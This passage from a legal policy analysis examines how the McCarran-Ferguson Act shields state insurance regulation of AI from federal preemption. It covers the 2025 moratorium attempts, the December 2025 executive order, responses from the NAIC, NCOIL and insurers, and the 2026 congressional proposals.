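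On either argument, a bulletin is protected from preemption only to the extent that a statute supports it. If a department asks to see an insurer's written AI program during an examination, it can rely on its examination statute, and a federal ban that blocked the request would interfere with the state's administrative regime. If the department tried to punish the insurer merely for having no program, it would struggle to name an enacted law that the ban impaired, though it would have much the same trouble finding a law to support the penalty without a ban.

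Rules for AI vendors are harder to defend. In *Pireno* the involvement of outsiders counted against the insurer, and the Court stressed that the Act exempts the "business of insurance", not the "business of insurance companies." A software firm that scores claims for an insurer closely resembles the committee of chiropractors in that case. The state would cite *Fabe* and argue that its rule is meant to control how insurers set prices or pay claims. But the majority in *Fabe* also said that a rule is not protected merely because it might indirectly help policyholders by making an insurer more reliable.

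Whether a state AI rule qualifies for protection under the McCarran-Ferguson Act would depend largely on whom it binds. A rule that forbids insurers to use a model unless the vendor opens it to examiners should qualify, because it binds insurers. A duty on the vendor itself, such as registration, is less certain to qualify. States do have a precedent for regulating organizations that serve insurers. After 1945, as the NAIC recounts, they adopted laws for licensing and regulating rating organizations, which help insurers set prices. But an AI developer, unlike a rating organization, may sell the same product to hospitals and banks.

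The strength of the argument also depends on the type of model. Pricing models are the easier case, since GAO's *Legal Principles Defining the Scope of the Federal Antitrust Exemption for Insurance* (2005) places ratemaking at the core of the business of insurance even under the narrower antitrust test. Claims software is harder. In *Pireno*, the Court treated the chiropractors' advice as ancillary because the insurer was free to disregard it. Software that denies claims on its own would be closer to claims adjustment itself, which the Court distinguished from outside advice.

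A general AI law that also covers insurers has the weakest claim to protection. Colorado's SB 24-205, since revised, aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination across the economy. It covered employment, housing, credit and health care as well as insurance, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026). A state could ask a court to protect only the part that applies to insurers, because the Court in *Fabe* divided Ohio's statute in a similar way. But Ohio's statute, unlike a general AI law, belonged to a body of law written for insurance companies. The problem may seldom arise. Birrane reports that states with comprehensive AI laws, such as Texas, have left insurers' regulated activities to their insurance departments.

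### How Congress could get around the Act

The McCarran-Ferguson Act is an ordinary statute, so a later Congress can override it, and after *Barnett Bank* it can do so with very little drafting. If the House had listed insurance among the activities its moratorium covered, the argument in footnote 5 would probably have failed on the first question. Congress has cut back the Act before. In January 2021 President Trump signed a law, which the NAIC had opposed, ending the antitrust exemption for health and dental insurers.

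A carve-out carries a small risk because it would have to mention insurance. If Congress exempted only some insurance rules, such as those on pricing, an insurer could argue that Congress had specifically considered insurance and meant the ban to cover the rest. The NAIC asked for an exemption for state regulation of AI "as used by the business of insurance", which is broad enough to avoid most of this problem. It is less clear whether that wording would cover duties on vendors.

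Birrane finds it hard to imagine Congress dismantling state insurance regulation for the sake of AI. She thinks Congress could more realistically lose patience with the way states review models. A vendor must have the same model reviewed separately in every state where insurers use it, and the standards differ, so a national launch can take a very long time. Congress once gave states a deadline to make insurance agent licensing uniform or lose authority over it, and the states complied.

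A condition on federal grants avoids the Act in a different way. Under the Senate's revised moratorium, a state could have turned down the new broadband money and kept enforcing its AI rules. Its insurance law would have remained valid, so a court might well have found that the federal statute did not invalidate, impair or supersede it. States could reply that *Humana* defined "impair" to include weakening a law, and that the threat of losing billions of dollars weakens one. This argument is a stretch, because the state itself would choose whether to stop enforcing its law.

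A governor who wanted the broadband money could accept conditions that restricted the insurance commissioner without the commissioner's agreement. The Center for American Progress read the Senate's June 5 text as applying the ban even to states that refused the money. If that reading is right, the ban would be an ordinary prohibition rather than a funding condition, and reverse preemption would apply to it.

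### The December 2025 executive order

In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to act against state AI laws through lawsuits, funding conditions and regulation. Birrane expected the order's effect on insurance to be "minimal", arguing that state insurance laws reverse preempt general federal law and guidance, including executive orders. Carlton Fields pointed out that this reasoning has a gap, because section 1012(b) restricts an "Act of Congress" and an executive order is not one.

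Carlton Fields is right about the wording, but the gap matters little because the order cannot displace state law by itself. Birrane acknowledges this, and Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that the order "does not (and cannot) preempt state law." An agency that tried to override a state insurance rule would have to rely on an Act of Congress, and the three questions would apply to that Act. Birrane drafted the Bulletin and has an obvious attachment to it, but her conclusion doesn't depend on her impartiality.

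The McCarran-Ferguson Act does not protect state insurance laws that interfere with the president's foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments on compensating Holocaust victims. The Act did not save the law because it limits Congress's use of its commerce power, not the president's power over foreign affairs. The December order mentions America's "global AI dominance", but a domestic rule on homeowners' premiums does not conflict with any comparable agreement.

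The order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states. One of its main legal grounds is the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that states may not burden interstate commerce too heavily even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Congress can waive this limit and has done so for insurance. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Western and Southern Life Insurance Company v. State Board of Equalization* (1981) that the McCarran-Ferguson Act "removed all Commerce Clause limitations" on state power to regulate and tax insurance. InsuranceNewsNet's *Legislators 'greatly disturbed' by Trump order hijacking oversight of AI* quotes the law firm Gibson Dunn as doubting that preemption or Commerce Clause suits would succeed even against state AI laws in general. Insurance rules have the added protection of McCarran-Ferguson, which might not extend to vendor rules and general AI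 laws.

The Act does not protect state laws from First Amendment challenges, because Congress cannot waive constitutional rights by statute. The order singles out laws that compel disclosures or make AI models alter "truthful outputs". If a state required insurers to tell customers when the insurers use AI, it would have to defend that rule as it would in any other industry. Courts tend to be lenient about rules requiring businesses to make short factual disclosures, so a plain notice requirement would probably survive.

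Insurers can also still bring equal protection claims, as they did in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Metropolitan Life Ins. Co. v. Ward*. They challenged a state tax on that ground because the McCarran-Ferguson Act had taken away their Commerce Clause argument. In 2026 the federal government joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's SB 24-205, arguing that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes effectively forces developers to consider race and sex when they build models. Sullivan & Cromwell warns that insurance rules with similar language could face the same challenge. Colorado's testing rule for life insurers, which also requires corrections, looks the most vulnerable.

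The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices preempts state AI laws. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, section 1012(b) of the U.S. Code, the FTC Act applies to insurance only where state law does not regulate it. A state that already regulates deception by insurers therefore has a strong argument against preemption by the FTC Act, even if it has no rule written for AI. Sullivan & Cromwell rates the risk to insurance regulation from this part of the order as minimal. The NAIC warns, however, that authority would pass to the FTC if states stopped regulating. The rule also gives less protection to state laws on AI vendors, since a company that only sells software may not be in the business of insurance.

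## The NAIC's response to later federal measures

On November 17, 2025, less than five months after the Senate's 99-1 vote, House majority leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were trying to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The NDAA is the annual defense bill and often carries unrelated measures. President Trump backed the idea the next day and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the ban a "poison pill". The sponsors had not yet published the ban's wording.

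### The December 2025 letter

On December 4, the NAIC (2025) wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers, declaring "strong opposition to any proposal" for a broad federal moratorium on state authority over AI. In June it had expressed "concerns" about one provision of one bill and asked the Senate to reject the moratorium "or explicitly carve out" insurance. In December it changed this wording to "or, at minimum, explicitly carve out". The NAIC would still accept a moratorium that exempted insurance regulators, but that exemption was now its minimum demand.

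Most of the letter repeats the June arguments about spreadsheets, model reviews and legal uncertainty, as well as the footnote on reverse preemption. The NAIC improved one argument by adding "automated decision system", the term in the House bill that most clearly covered ordinary statistics, to the definitions it objected to. But it had no text to criticize, so it had to argue from "prior drafts" and could not know whether Scalise's version would keep those definitions or exempt general laws.

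The NAIC also told Congress that state regulators "continue to develop model laws". This overstated their progress on AI, since they were still arguing about whether to write a model law on it.

Congress left the ban out of the final defense bill, so its leaders did not have to decide whether insurance should be exempt. Trump turned to an executive order instead. Reporters had seen a draft in November, and he signed the final version on December 11.

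### What the executive order directs

Because a president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, Trump gave instructions to federal agencies. The text, printed as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains these main steps:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, the list must cover laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers or users of AI to disclose information unconstitutionally.
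- States with laws on the list would lose access, as far as federal law allows, to broadband money left over after network construction. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC must explain when federal law on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
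- Two White House advisers must draft a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflict with the order.

The advisers could not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, on AI data centers (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own use of AI. The law firm Foley & Lardner pointed out that insurance is not on this list. But the list ends with "other topics as shall be determined", so the administration could have protected insurance regulation without amending the order.

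The order singles out only one state law, a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination". This is SB 24-205, the state's general AI law, not its 2021 law on insurers. The two are easy to confuse because InsuranceNewsNet described Colorado's insurance rules directly after reporting the criticism.

Insurance rules could still have ended up on the Commerce Department's list. Lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher warned in *AI Executive Order Seeks to Establish a Federal Standard* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025) that any rule the department found onerous might lead to a lawsuit or a grant condition. They thought there were few candidates, because most states had issued only nonbinding guidance and Colorado alone had a statute and regulations on insurers' AI. That overlooks California's statute on who may decide that care is medically unnecessary, but the general point holds, because the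 federal government had little to sue over in a state with only the NAIC's Model Bulletin.

### How regulators, legislators and insurers responded

In its *Statement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners on AI Executive Order* (2025), dated December 16, the NAIC expressed "deep concern" and asked the administration to rethink the order, or at least to confirm that states regulate insurers' use of AI. The NAIC was repeating its earlier request for a carve-out, this time to the president.

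The NAIC's arguments against the House moratorium did not fit the order well. The NAIC warned that the order could affect routine analytical tools "even when no true AI is involved". That objection made sense against the moratorium, which had very broad definitions, but the order does not define AI and bans nothing by itself. The NAIC also left its best legal argument, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, out of the statement and only referred readers to the two letters that discuss it. It did not mention the open-ended last item in the list of protected subjects either, which the administration could easily have used to grant the NAIC's request.

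Although Iowa commissioner Doug Ommen thought an NAIC model law on AI was premature, he defended state authority at an NAIC meeting four days before the order. He called commissioners' coordinated supervision of AI "necessary, effective and consistent with federal law".

NCOIL, the organization of state insurance legislators, used stronger language. NCOIL (2025) announced on December 15 that its officers were "greatly disturbed" and expected the courts to have a say on the "questionable Order". The officers defended legislators' right to make AI policy and argued that constituents should not lose state protections while Washington was gridlocked. They did not ask for an insurance exemption.

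America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP), the trade association for health insurers, disagreed with the NAIC. It favored a consistent national framework, which it said would reduce burdens and costs, according to *Insurers and states split over Trump AI preemption order* (Recamara, 2025). AHIP wanted high-level rules based on risk, protection for proprietary information and deference to industry standards. It opposed broad outside audits and a right for individuals to sue.

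Health insurers had particular reasons to welcome federal rules because they faced both lawsuits over automated denials and new state limits on who may deny care. But in Recamara's account, AHIP did not ask the federal government to take over insurance supervision. The headline also implies a wider split than the evidence supports, since the main associations of property, life and mutual insurers did not reply to Recamara's request for comment. These associations may have disliked both a patchwork of state AI laws and a public fight with the commissioners who regulate their members.

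### What the order had produced by late 2026

In a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The table also includes later developments.

| Step | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| List of onerous state laws | March 11 | Still unpublished in late June |
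| Broadband funding condition | March 11 | Delayed; states still lacked full guidance in late September |
| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list in late June |
| FTC policy statement | March 11 | Proposed version, with comments due July 31 |
| Proposal for a federal law | None | Published in March |

None of these steps appears to have affected a rule written for insurers. The closest case was xAI's April 9 lawsuit against Colorado's SB 24-205, a law that also covered insurance. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that.

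Jung credited the task force with this win, but the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force. The speed of the result suggests the state gave way before a judge had fully considered the merits. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one that exempts insurance, but its separate rules for insurers stayed in place.

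The FTC also targeted Colorado. In its proposed statement, the FTC (2026) argued that companies may deceive consumers if they distort AI outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes, and that a state law requiring such distortion is preempted where it conflicts with federal rules. Its main example, the Colorado act, was by then out of date; Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) already describes the act as "since-revised". Someone could use the same argument against Colorado's requirement that life insurers correct racial discrimination in their models, though the FTC Act does not apply to insurers' conduct that a state already regulates. The FTC appears not to have issued a final statement by December.

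The funding threat involved more money, $21 billion according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the program, was to explain how states could spend the money and which states might be ineligible. It postponed the guidance in March. State officials had mixed feelings about a new policy notice in September, according to Neenan (2026) in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that at the end of that month states were still waiting to learn how they could use all the funds.

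FCC chairman Brendan Carr told Congress that his agency would open its proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. The FCC had separately asked in September 2025 about preempting state AI laws. California's attorney general and 23 others objected to that inquiry a week after Trump signed the order.

The order may still have discouraged some states, since a legislature can drop a bill for fear of losing broadband money without saying so. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. The NAIC's prediction that insurers would delay investments is harder to check, and the NAIC has offered no example of such a delay.

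### The NAIC's position in 2026

In its March 2026 issue brief, the NAIC focused on Congress and did not mention the executive order. It argued that a moratorium would create "regulatory gaps". This is a sound objection to a ban like the one the House passed, because there is no federal insurance regulator to take over when a state has to stop enforcing a rule.

The brief also contains no request for a carve-out. But a federal law that exempted insurance would be consistent with the NAIC's conclusion that insurance regulation should stay with the states, so the NAIC's position had probably not changed much.

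In the same month, the NAIC also responded to specific preemption language in a draft revision of the privacy rules in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial companies. On March 17 the NAIC (2026) told the House Financial Services Committee, which was considering the draft, that it strongly opposed the "broad preemption of State privacy and security laws as applied to the insurance sector". As in its AI letters, the NAIC included a fallback. If Congress went ahead anyway, the NAIC wanted it to keep the clauses that let state insurance authorities enforce the federal rules and adopt regulations consistent with them.

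The NAIC made one concession on privacy that it had not made in its AI letters. It wrote that "Federal standards may provide a floor", as long as states could add stronger protections for insurance customers. It also had better evidence on privacy than on AI. Every state had adopted the model privacy regulation that the NAIC wrote in response to the 1999 law, so it could say that the draft would displace proven rules without identifying a gap in them. About half the states had adopted its AI bulletin, and its AI evaluation tool was just entering its pilot.

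NCOIL restated its own position on April 19 in its *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026). It called the executive order "constitutionally questionable" and argued that states keep their authority over insurers' AI until Congress passes a law specifically about insurance. The resolution went to congressional leaders, but its requests are for the states, which NCOIL encouraged to harmonize their rules and protect consumers, by legislation if necessary.

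NCOIL also wanted "proper legislative oversight of its regulators". The NAIC was defending what commissioners can do under existing statutes, while NCOIL was defending the power of legislatures to write new ones and supervise the commissioners. A narrow carve-out for "state regulation" of AI might satisfy the NAIC but leave NCOIL arguing about whether it covered future laws.

In August, NAIC president Scott White told commissioners that the Treasury had "reaffirmed its support of the state-based system" during and after a May meeting with Secretary Scott Bessent. The NAIC transcript shows that the meeting was about private credit (loans made outside banks and public markets), in which life insurers have invested heavily. White did not say that Bessent had discussed AI, and the executive order gives the Treasury no role. His remark is therefore weak evidence that the administration would exempt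 insurers' AI from preemption.

The NAIC had also drawn criticism from the left over private credit. Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reported that in September the NAIC had to defend its supervision of those investments to Senator Elizabeth Warren. Support for state insurance regulation does not strictly follow party lines, and a Democrat who opposes preempting state AI laws may still want more federal oversight of insurers.

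### What the 2026 proposals would do to insurance rules

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legislative recommendation the order called for, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to spare generally applicable laws, including those that protect consumers and prevent fraud. Insurance is again missing from the protected subjects.

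Under this proposal, a commissioner could probably still reject the homeowners insurer's 25% surcharge on old roofs, since the rate statute applies regardless of how the insurer calculates its prices. An insurer might argue that a statute covering only insurers is not "generally applicable". The administration's examples of laws that would not be preempted make that argument look weak, but Congress should settle the question in the text of the federal law.

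Rules written specifically for AI would be more exposed to preemption. The White House says states should not unduly burden the use of AI "for activity that would be lawful if performed without AI". Setting life insurance premiums is lawful without AI, so an insurer could cite that language to challenge Colorado's testing requirement. The state would answer that unfair discrimination is unlawful with or without AI, and that testing is how insurers detect it.

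In the framework, the White House also opposes a new federal AI regulator and prefers to rely on "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise". This helps the NAIC because the bodies with that expertise in insurance are mostly state departments, although the White House probably meant federal agencies.

Two Senate proposals were less direct. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released a draft in March that would preempt state laws that conflict with it. Todd Young and Maria Cantwell proposed having a federal center help agencies develop voluntary best practices for AI. Jung thought this could let federal agencies occupy the whole field and displace state law by implication. That seems unlikely for insurance, because a general federal statute has to overcome the McCarran-Ferguson Act and a state rule can hardly conflict with a voluntary practice.

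The Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on June 4, was much narrower than the moratorium Obernolte had defended a year earlier. It would preempt state regulation "specifically targeting" the development of AI models, and only for three years. States could still enforce general laws and rules on the distribution, offering or use of AI products. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

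This draft would leave most insurance rules in place, including those on rate review, claims and customer notices, because they govern how insurers use models. Jung's account of the draft mentions no insurance exemption, but regulators would need an exemption less than they did in 2025.

Some doubt about state authority would remain where an insurer builds its own model. If an examiner asked what data the insurer used to train it, the insurer could object that the state was regulating development, and the examiner would reply that the question was part of reviewing a price the insurer already charges. The same distinction between developing a model and using or offering it would affect the NAIC's planned framework for vendors. A state could probably require a vendor to register before selling a pricing model to insurers, because the draft protects rules on offering AI products, but it would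 have more trouble telling the vendor how to train the model.

A House commission on AI quickly opposed the draft, saying that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and its co-chair Valerie Foushee denounced all attempts to preempt the states. The AI company Anthropic wanted any preemption to be interpreted narrowly, with doubts resolved in the states' favor.

The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and a Senate draft in September. The effect of either on insurance departments depends mainly on whether it covers the use of AI or only its development. In November, Trahan offered a revision that would preserve stronger state laws. This is close to the federal minimum the NAIC had accepted for privacy, and it would let Colorado keep its testing rule even if Congress wrote a weaker one.

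The NAIC appears to have taken no public position on any of these proposals, and White did not mention them in the August speech. The NAIC's silence on the June draft is understandable, since the draft would leave insurers' use of AI to the states. It is odder that the NAIC seems not to have commented publicly on the White House framework, which would preempt state limits on the use of AI and lacks the protection for insurance that the NAIC had asked the administration for three months earlier.

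None of the proposals moved quickly. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development by mid-September, but a law still looked some way off. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

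Control of Congress is due to change in January 2027, after Democratic gains in the 2026 elections. Claims Journal's *Two Architects of Key State AI Laws Come to Washington* (2026) credits two of the newcomers, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, with shaping their states' AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to persist but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard and pursue tougher oversight.

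A ban on state AI rules with no federal rules to replace them is therefore less likely than it was in June 2025. The NAIC may have to respond to federal AI rules that apply to insurers alongside state law. It has not said in its AI letters whether it would accept such rules. Bills that Congress has not passed when the current Congress ends will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
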